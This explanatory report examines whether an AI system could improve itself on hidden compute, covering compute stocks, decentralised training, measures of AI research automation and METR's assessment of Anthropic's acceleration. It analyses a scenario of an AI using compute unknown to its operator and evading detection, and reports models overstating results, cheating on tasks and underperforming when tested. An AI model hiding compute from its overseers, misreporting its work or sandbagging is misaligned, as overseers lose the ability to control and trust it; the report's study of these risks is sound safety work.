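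A government or company would have to build such a site, so somebody would know about it. An AI system could still use it without its operator's knowledge if the builders had obtained a copy of the system, or if some of the operator's staff had hidden the site from their colleagues. Satellites can't help find computing power hidden inside a known data centre. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, an error of that size could amount to 270 megawatts, enough for about 125,000 chips.

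### The sizes on one scale

Converting the stocks into chips like those at Colossus 2 makes it easier to compare their very different sizes. The power figures are for that many current chips. Older chips, which make up much of the smuggled and rented stock, need more power for the same work.

| Stock of compute | Equivalent in current chips | IT power | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
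| Folding@home at its peak | 500 | 1 MW | 0.1% |
| The $50 million pocket | 900 | 2 MW | 0.2% |
| 1% of Colossus 2 (invented share) | 4,400 | 9 MW | 1% |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 260,000 | 560 MW | 59% |
| Chips not traced to an owner, counted as H100s | 400,000 | 850 MW | 90% |
| Chips for rent | 3.6 million | 7,700 MW | 8 times as much |

The largest stocks are the least like the hidden compute in the scenario. Chips for rent have an owner who wants to be paid, smuggled chips have a buyer, and most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary companies that haven't been identified. Governments or researchers may not see these chips, but someone is managing them. An operator could more plausibly overlook a few hundred or a few thousand chips scattered among its own clusters and cloud accounts. That is enough to run many AI researchers, but the size of their experiments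 would depend partly on whether separate groups of chips can work together.

### Could scattered pockets train a model together?

The simplest way to divide up training is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their changes, which keeps the copies identical, and move on to the next batch of data.

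For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. This takes about 27 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection and 4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates. For the model in this example, that many exchanges would take almost 12 years over the slower connection and 11 days over the faster one, not counting the training itself.

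Newer methods exchange data much less often. In DiLoCo, published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the total change. Its researchers found that sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging data once every 500 steps would cut the 12 years to less than nine days.

Sites can also send less each time. They send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each, and save whatever they left out to add to a later exchange. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction therefore add up and are eventually sent.

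These savings make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and they drift further when there are more sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, a run spread over 10,000 sites would need six times as many calculations as one in a single data centre.

The largest completed run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it over ordinary internet connections with participants who could join and leave as they liked. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight B200 chips. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were working about 94.5%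 of the time. The model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023.

The run was impressive for such slow connections but small by the standards of leading developers. It took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, by the usual rule of six per parameter for each token of training text. That is roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. The participants had only about 160 chips working at a time. A single pocket of 900 chips has more than five times as many, and those chips don't need to exchange data over the internet.

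Orion-100B had more parameters but was only a demonstration. Cruz's team rented 48 older chips in five American data centres and stopped after about two days because of the cost. By then the model had trained on roughly a thousandth of the text that Covenant-72B used. Orion-100B's training method divides the model itself, so that each chip holds one sixteenth of it and passes intermediate results to the next. Machines too small to hold the whole model can therefore take part, but they have to communicate constantly. By compressing the results 64-fold, the team reached about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

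At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs spread over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will do so this decade, because it doesn't expect these projects to gather enough chips.

A hidden system would have a harder time than any of these projects. Covenant-72B's participants volunteered their machines in return for rewards, and the organisers could replace anyone who dropped out. The owners of hidden pockets of computing power wouldn't have agreed to their use, and any one of them might notice and switch the machines off. Network monitoring could also detect regular traffic between unrelated sites, even if each pocket looked unremarkable.

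### Why copies spread more easily than training

Running a finished model requires hardly any communication between sites, because each copy works on its own apart from receiving instructions and sending back results. Chan and colleagues assume that one AI researcher produces 500,000 tokens a day, which is about 2 megabytes of text. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second can send that in less than a second. The 200 gigabytes in a single exchange during training is 100,000 times as much. The model itself has to reach each site only once, unless the system replaces it with a better version.

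Each site needs enough memory for the whole model. Three of the chips in Cruz's experiment, with 80 gigabytes each, could just hold a model of 200 gigabytes. Most home computers have far too little memory, so several would have to split one copy between them and send each other data for every word the model produced. This makes hijacked home computers much less useful than data-centre chips with the same total nominal speed.

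Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, fall in between. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. Making the attempts takes much of the compute, and copies of the model can do it separately. The copies can be a few updates old, so slow connections matter less. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way, using attempts from more than 800 machines. The machines that made the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI likewise expects that much of the compute in a very large future project would go to generating data and making attempts, which are easier to spread out than a model's main training.

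A system with several small pockets could therefore divide its AI researchers among them, along with much of the work of training its existing model further. It would still have nowhere to run experiments close to the size of its operator's largest models, because such experiments need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The operator's own researchers are also most likely to be waiting for chips of that kind.

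## How much AI research can AI systems already do themselves?

However many chips it found, an AI system on hidden compute would have to choose research problems, correct its mistakes and judge the results without its operator's staff to improve itself. By late 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were publishing figures on how much of this work their AI systems did. All the figures rose steeply, but they measure different things.

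| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by its AI system, Claude | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude does with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that AI agents complete unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
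| OpenAI research tasks of four to eight hours that AI agents complete unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

The hours in the last two rows are the time a person would need for the task.

### Who writes the code?

Chan and colleagues take the two Anthropic figures from the company's own reports. The first covers lines of code entering Anthropic's main codebase that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because other programs, not people, generate some of the rest. The company's leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, put Claude's share at 90% or more.

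AI can write a large share of the code while doing a much smaller share of the work. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code (an invented figure) and AI takes over four fifths of that. The same job then takes 68% of the time it used to, so the engineers are about 1.5 times as productive. This overstates the gain, since they also have to instruct the AI and check what it wrote. One guess, published on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has little value.

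The amount of code written is also a poor measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll, 130 people in Anthropic's research teams compared their output using the company's newest model with what they would have produced without any AI, and their answers suggested a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues thought that figure too high, and Anthropic also expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller.

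OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. OpenAI's question is as hypothetical as Anthropic's, and the benefit may really differ between the two companies. But the gap between 1.7 and 4 suggests that researchers have only a rough idea of how much AI helps them.

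AI progress depends on compute as well as staff productivity, and people also disagree about how much a gain in productivity speeds it up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. The post's own guess is that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. If that is right, a company whose staff worked four times as fast would be close to doubling its overall progress.

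### Who does the whole task?

The 26% figure is more relevant to a hidden system because it concerns whole pieces of work. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a scale Epoch AI proposed, ranging from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely on its own.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, chat messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level on the scale. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work. More than 90% of the work was at the level of human-AI collaboration or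 higher, but Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

So a person still gave the instructions for the 26% and supervised the result. The rise from 1% in five months also doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. The scale has only a few levels, so Claude can gradually take over more of a task without changing the index until the task reaches the next level, and many tasks may reach it at about the same time. The grading could also be inaccurate, since one Claude model judged what another had contributed.

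The OpenAI figures in the table come from the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Easier tasks would raise the success rate even if the agents were no better, while more ambitious ones would make the rate understate the agents' improvement. More ambitious tasks seem more likely, because OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) notes that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

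Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A hidden system would need to be good at writing this code because it would have few chips, and the code determines how many AI researchers those chips can run.

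In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, but very little of their output was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

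### Research with a score to aim for

AI systems do best when somebody has already chosen the goal and a way to score the result. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't mean real training got 52 times faster. Still, the models overtook people at this kind of work in less than a year.

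METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tested people and AI working together on a similar task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so better engineers couldn't skew the result by choosing the better model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered only one task and didn't measure how either group would have done without AI.

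In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents had more freedom. They proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared what they found. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. On the project's scale, 0% means the stronger model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

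About three hours of the $50 million pocket's budget would cover such a project, so a hidden system wouldn't need much compute for research on this scale. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, and a system with a small pocket would have little spare compute to discover such a failure.

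In each of these cases, a score showed which attempts had worked. An AI system would have more difficulty improving its own ability to do AI research, because nobody has an equally good measure of that ability.

### Can the systems judge what is worth trying?

Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, for example while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's answer or the researcher's choice was better. It picked the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

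Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, which made it easier for the models to do better. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but the 20% figure suggests that good researchers were still well ahead of them in the spring of 2026.

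### Research that has to produce something new

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI systems can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper describing it. They ran their own experiments, which cost thousands of dollars in chip time.

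OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already had information about the human method.

The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked. Researchers try many ideas that fail and rarely publish those, so an ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The 15% doesn't mean, then, that the model was 15% as good as a human researcher. But to get ahead of its operator, a system has to find ideas of about this quality, since the operator's staff can already use published ideas.

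Epoch AI found that models also fell short on its own everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

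Chan and colleagues mention an automated pipeline that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which reviewers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and an accepted paper may not lead to a better model.

### What would a system have to do on its own?

In all these projects, the AI systems used compute that people had given them for the purpose. People also chose the problem and, in most cases, decided how to tell whether a solution was good. Inside the companies, people set the direction of the research and decide which results to build into the next model.

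A system on hidden compute with no staff would have to do all of this work itself. It would need to divide its few chips between thinking and experiments and keep the software on them running. It would have to pick a weakness it could fix with those chips and design a test that measures it properly. Then it would have to build the improvement into a working new version and check that this version hadn't become worse at something else. It could borrow some plans from published research or its operator's records, but it would still have to decide which ones suited its situation.

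The hardest part of doing AI research may be, for an AI system, noticing its own mistakes. Suppose one round of improvement takes ten tasks in a row, each of which would take a person four to eight hours, and the round works only if all ten are right. Suppose also that the system completes 35% of such tasks correctly, with independent chances each time. If it never notices a failure, it has about 1 chance in 36,000 of getting all ten right. If it notices every failure and can try again, it needs about 29 attempts in total on average, which is easy for a system that works day and night. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, because tests catch many programming errors, but trying again doesn't help much if a system keeps failing a task for the same reason.

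The overstated results in Epoch AI's test are therefore a bad sign for a system working alone. An operator's staff can catch a false result and reject it. Without them, the system would build on that result, and after several rounds it might be no better than when it started, even though its records showed steady progress. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among the known weaknesses of current systems. In a hidden system, these weaknesses would give both the system and its operator a false picture of its progress.

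The evidence suggests that AI systems in late 2026 could do most of the programming and much of the experimental work needed for a self-improvement loop, but could not yet reliably run the whole loop. A hidden copy could probably find some real improvements, but to continue for many rounds without people, it would need better judgement than has been found in these studies so far.

### What do forecasters infer?

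Some forecasts extrapolate from the recent growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if this length kept doubling about every four months, AI systems could in 2027 complete tasks that take a person weeks. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

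These forecasts depend on whether AI systems can learn to choose problems and judge results. Evidence from inside companies, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns people and AI working together with a leading developer's compute, and much of the benefit could come from programming and routine experiments. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be one more skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The company also argues that such judgement may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. This second argument applies less to a hidden system, which has few chips for scaling anything up.

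OpenAI's task data offer one way to check these forecasts during 2027. Between March and October 2026, the odds that an agent would complete a task unaided (successes divided by failures) grew 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds kept growing at these rates, agents would complete about 87% of both kinds by December 2027. This simple projection rests on two measurements, and the mix of tasks changed between them, so a small shortfall would be only weak evidence against the forecasts. But if completion rates levelled off at 50% or 60%, AI would be unlikely to manage projects of several months by mid-2028, since these contain many such tasks.

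Success on such tasks would not be enough to prove the forecasters right. A better test would repeat Epoch AI's experiment with human methods that the newest models haven't seen. Automated research would be arriving later than these forecasts imply if, in mid-2028, those models still achieved only a fraction of the human gain and Anthropic's index still showed almost no work that Claude does entirely on its own. If the slowdown were deliberate, however, the forecasts would remain untested.

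## Can developers measure how fast their systems are improving?

An operator that can't measure how fast its known systems are improving has little chance of judging one it doesn't know about. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out how much faster the company's models were improving than before. Its best estimate was about twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was hard to say by how much. Part of the difficulty comes from the tools used to measure improvement.

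### Benchmark indexes

Developers can track progress by giving every new model the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, until models get nearly everything right and their scores are too close to tell them apart. Researchers call this *saturation*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. It also warns that public test questions can leak into training data, and that a model's score depends on the software used to run it.

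Indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones still separate the models once they all score near the maximum on the easy ones. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has never released.

The drawback of an index is that it has no natural unit. Nobody can check directly whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom. The comparison depends on assumptions about how much harder some tasks are than others. These assumptions matter little for ranking models, but a lot for deciding whether progress is speeding up, because stretching the top of the scale makes progress across the same series of models seem to accelerate.

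### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a natural unit, the hours a skilled person needs for a task. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours on METR's software tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) doesn't take the second number literally, although Cotra works at METR. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, often had to guess how long they would take a person, and was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later measured 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, again near the limit of the task suite.

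If horizons double every 131 days, as they have on average since 2023, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers almost 16 months of progress, and the interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers almost a year. METR could be fairly sure that a newer model was better than an older one, since both had attempted the same tasks, but its estimate of how good the newer one was could be off by many months of progress.

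METR updated its test suite in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that take judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on judgement tasks are directly relevant to self-improvement, but these tasks are harder to grade because people have to decide what counts as a good answer.

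Long time horizons on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from index scores with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He used the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes).

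Part of this gap may be artificial. Naam discusses three objections: index scores may be a poor way to estimate horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even so, an operator that relied only on tests could greatly overestimate how much work its systems get done.

Tests can also understate what a system can do, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested or perform below their ability. Repeating the test many times would average out random errors, but not errors of this kind.

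### Staff surveys and experiments

Researchers can ask staff at AI companies, who use the newest systems every day, how much the systems help, but the answers depend on whether they are asked about value or speed. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and its speed by 3. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

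Experiments should be more reliable than opinions, but they have become harder to run. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up study no longer gave a reliable result. Participants had to do some tasks without AI, and more and more programmers refused. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It also could not tell how long a task took when somebody had several AI agents working at once.

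Counting lines of code avoids these problems but requires strong assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff add each day. He calculates that if each line is as good as before 2025 and the code is no more verbose, AI coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

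### Indicators from inside the company

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen indicators, which they recommend using together because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. Their main concern is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, since AI agents leave detailed records of their work and people who no longer write code have more time to check it. It could also widen the gap, since agents produce more work to check, and people who stop doing research themselves may lose the knowledge they need to find errors. These are some of the indicators:

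| Indicator | What the company records | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | How much less compute it takes each year to reach a given test score | The gain may come from better data or larger training runs, not from AI's research |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, and on directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
| Defects | Faults in AI-made code and analyses, and when somebody found them | Reviewers may miss the kinds of error that AI makes |
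| Use of compute | How much compute goes to each research activity | Somebody has to classify every use correctly |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which an AI system worked against the research process | The company can count only the cases it detects |
| Staged attempts | The share of deliberate test incidents that the company's monitoring catches | Real incidents may look different |

Staff numbers are also on the list, but a company might not shrink as AI takes over its research. As long as some tasks still need people, AI can make each person more valuable, so the company has a reason to keep hiring until shortly before the last tasks are automated.

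In early 2026, most of these indicators were still proposals. Companies had the raw data for some, such as headcount and spending, but other indicators required new software or agreed definitions. Two companies that defined a "defect" or a "human review" differently could not compare their results.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure how fast a leading developer is progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It used Anthropic's models for free but took no payment.

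METR could see the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to test those models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. That is the right date for studying self-improvement, because a model can help with research long before its public release, or without ever being released.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The table shows METR's figures alongside two that Anthropic published with its models in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) cites Anthropic's figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

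| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR, main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

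At 1.9 times the old rate, the models made as much progress in one year as they previously made in almost two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes mainly from different assumptions about how difficult the tasks are, which is the problem of the missing unit. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the rate of progress has barely changed or almost tripled.

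METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report would not have settled the matter. Most but not all of the METR team agreed on a doubling.

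METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

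### Why the estimates differ

METR considered two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If only the first explanation is right, the true acceleration is smaller than the main estimate.

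Critics have also proposed that the scores jumped once instead of speeding up. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at that point with no change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. This acceleration would be smaller than METR's but still substantial.

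The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could instead be a one-time gain from training models to reason. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have made the same gain a year later. At both companies, the pace seems to have been roughly steady after the change.

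This fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is for October 2026, by which time AI may have become the main cause. A steady pace isn't evidence against that, because new ideas get harder to find and research effort has to grow just to keep progress at the same speed. But METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted, so outsiders can't judge how well they answer nostalgebraist's question.

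Industry-wide measures can also show growth speeding up when no single company's growth has. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Growth in the total sped up because the faster-growing company became a larger part of it. An index of the industry's best model can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

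The remaining dispute is about compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for testing ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

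If labour and experiment compute both double, software progress becomes twice as fast. If only labour doubles, it becomes 1.46 times as fast, a little less than half of that increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% once we allow for the extra experiment compute.

His correction makes a large difference to the hidden-compute scenario. Anthropic may have bought more chips for experiments because of AI, but it still had to buy them. A hidden system can't buy chips, so it would get only the part of the acceleration that comes from better labour.

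### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in three steps how much faster AI must have made Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress there. The calculation uses only the public version of METR's report.

1. **From all progress to software progress.** Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference. Suppose software used to supply half of all progress. It must then advance three times as fast to double the total. If it used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
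2. **From software progress to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important and that experiment compute has grown no faster than before. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution must keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months at that pace, Cotra thinks the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

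She stresses that the real number could be much higher or lower. A tenfold increase would also help much more than having ten times the staff. It would be as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day outside the company. Redwood Research calls this *serial labour acceleration*, and explains that a value of 4 would make having today's AI as useful as having employees who fit four hours of work into each hour without it.

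The second step affects the result most. If software must advance 2.5 times as fast, squaring gives a required staff speed-up of about 6. If labour had half as much influence as experiment compute, the required speed-up would be about 16. If experiment compute rose along with labour, as Tadepalli expects, it would be only 2.5. These differences explain why other estimates of the staff speed-up needed to double progress range from five (Redwood Research) to about forty (Anthropic).

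As support, Cotra cites Anthropic staff, who said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. According to Brinsa, this figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The polls asked about people's own work, which may include many tasks that do little for the next model. The estimates of 10 and 12 roughly agree, but both could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

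Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions readers might draw from such figures. He now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer, because AI is already better at this work than he had realised and is improving faster. He changed his view only moderately on whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Progress at about twice the old speed rules out the tightest compute bottlenecks, but not those that become important later. If labour alone had made software progress two to three times as fast, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would hardly be possible, because it limits the gain to a doubling. An elasticity of 0.7 would still fit, because it allows up to a sixfold gain.

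Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis. Davidson counts the finding as some evidence against a strong dependence on methods that work only at large scale, but METR studied a company that could keep adding compute.

### Did Anthropic know how fast it was going?

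A factor of two matters in practice at Anthropic. Cotra explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company assesses such matters in its published risk reports, two of which METR has reviewed.

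Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its review that May, METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. Much of the evidence came from a staff survey, and METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly worded. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but by then METR's own tests and the lack of any reported automation also supported it.

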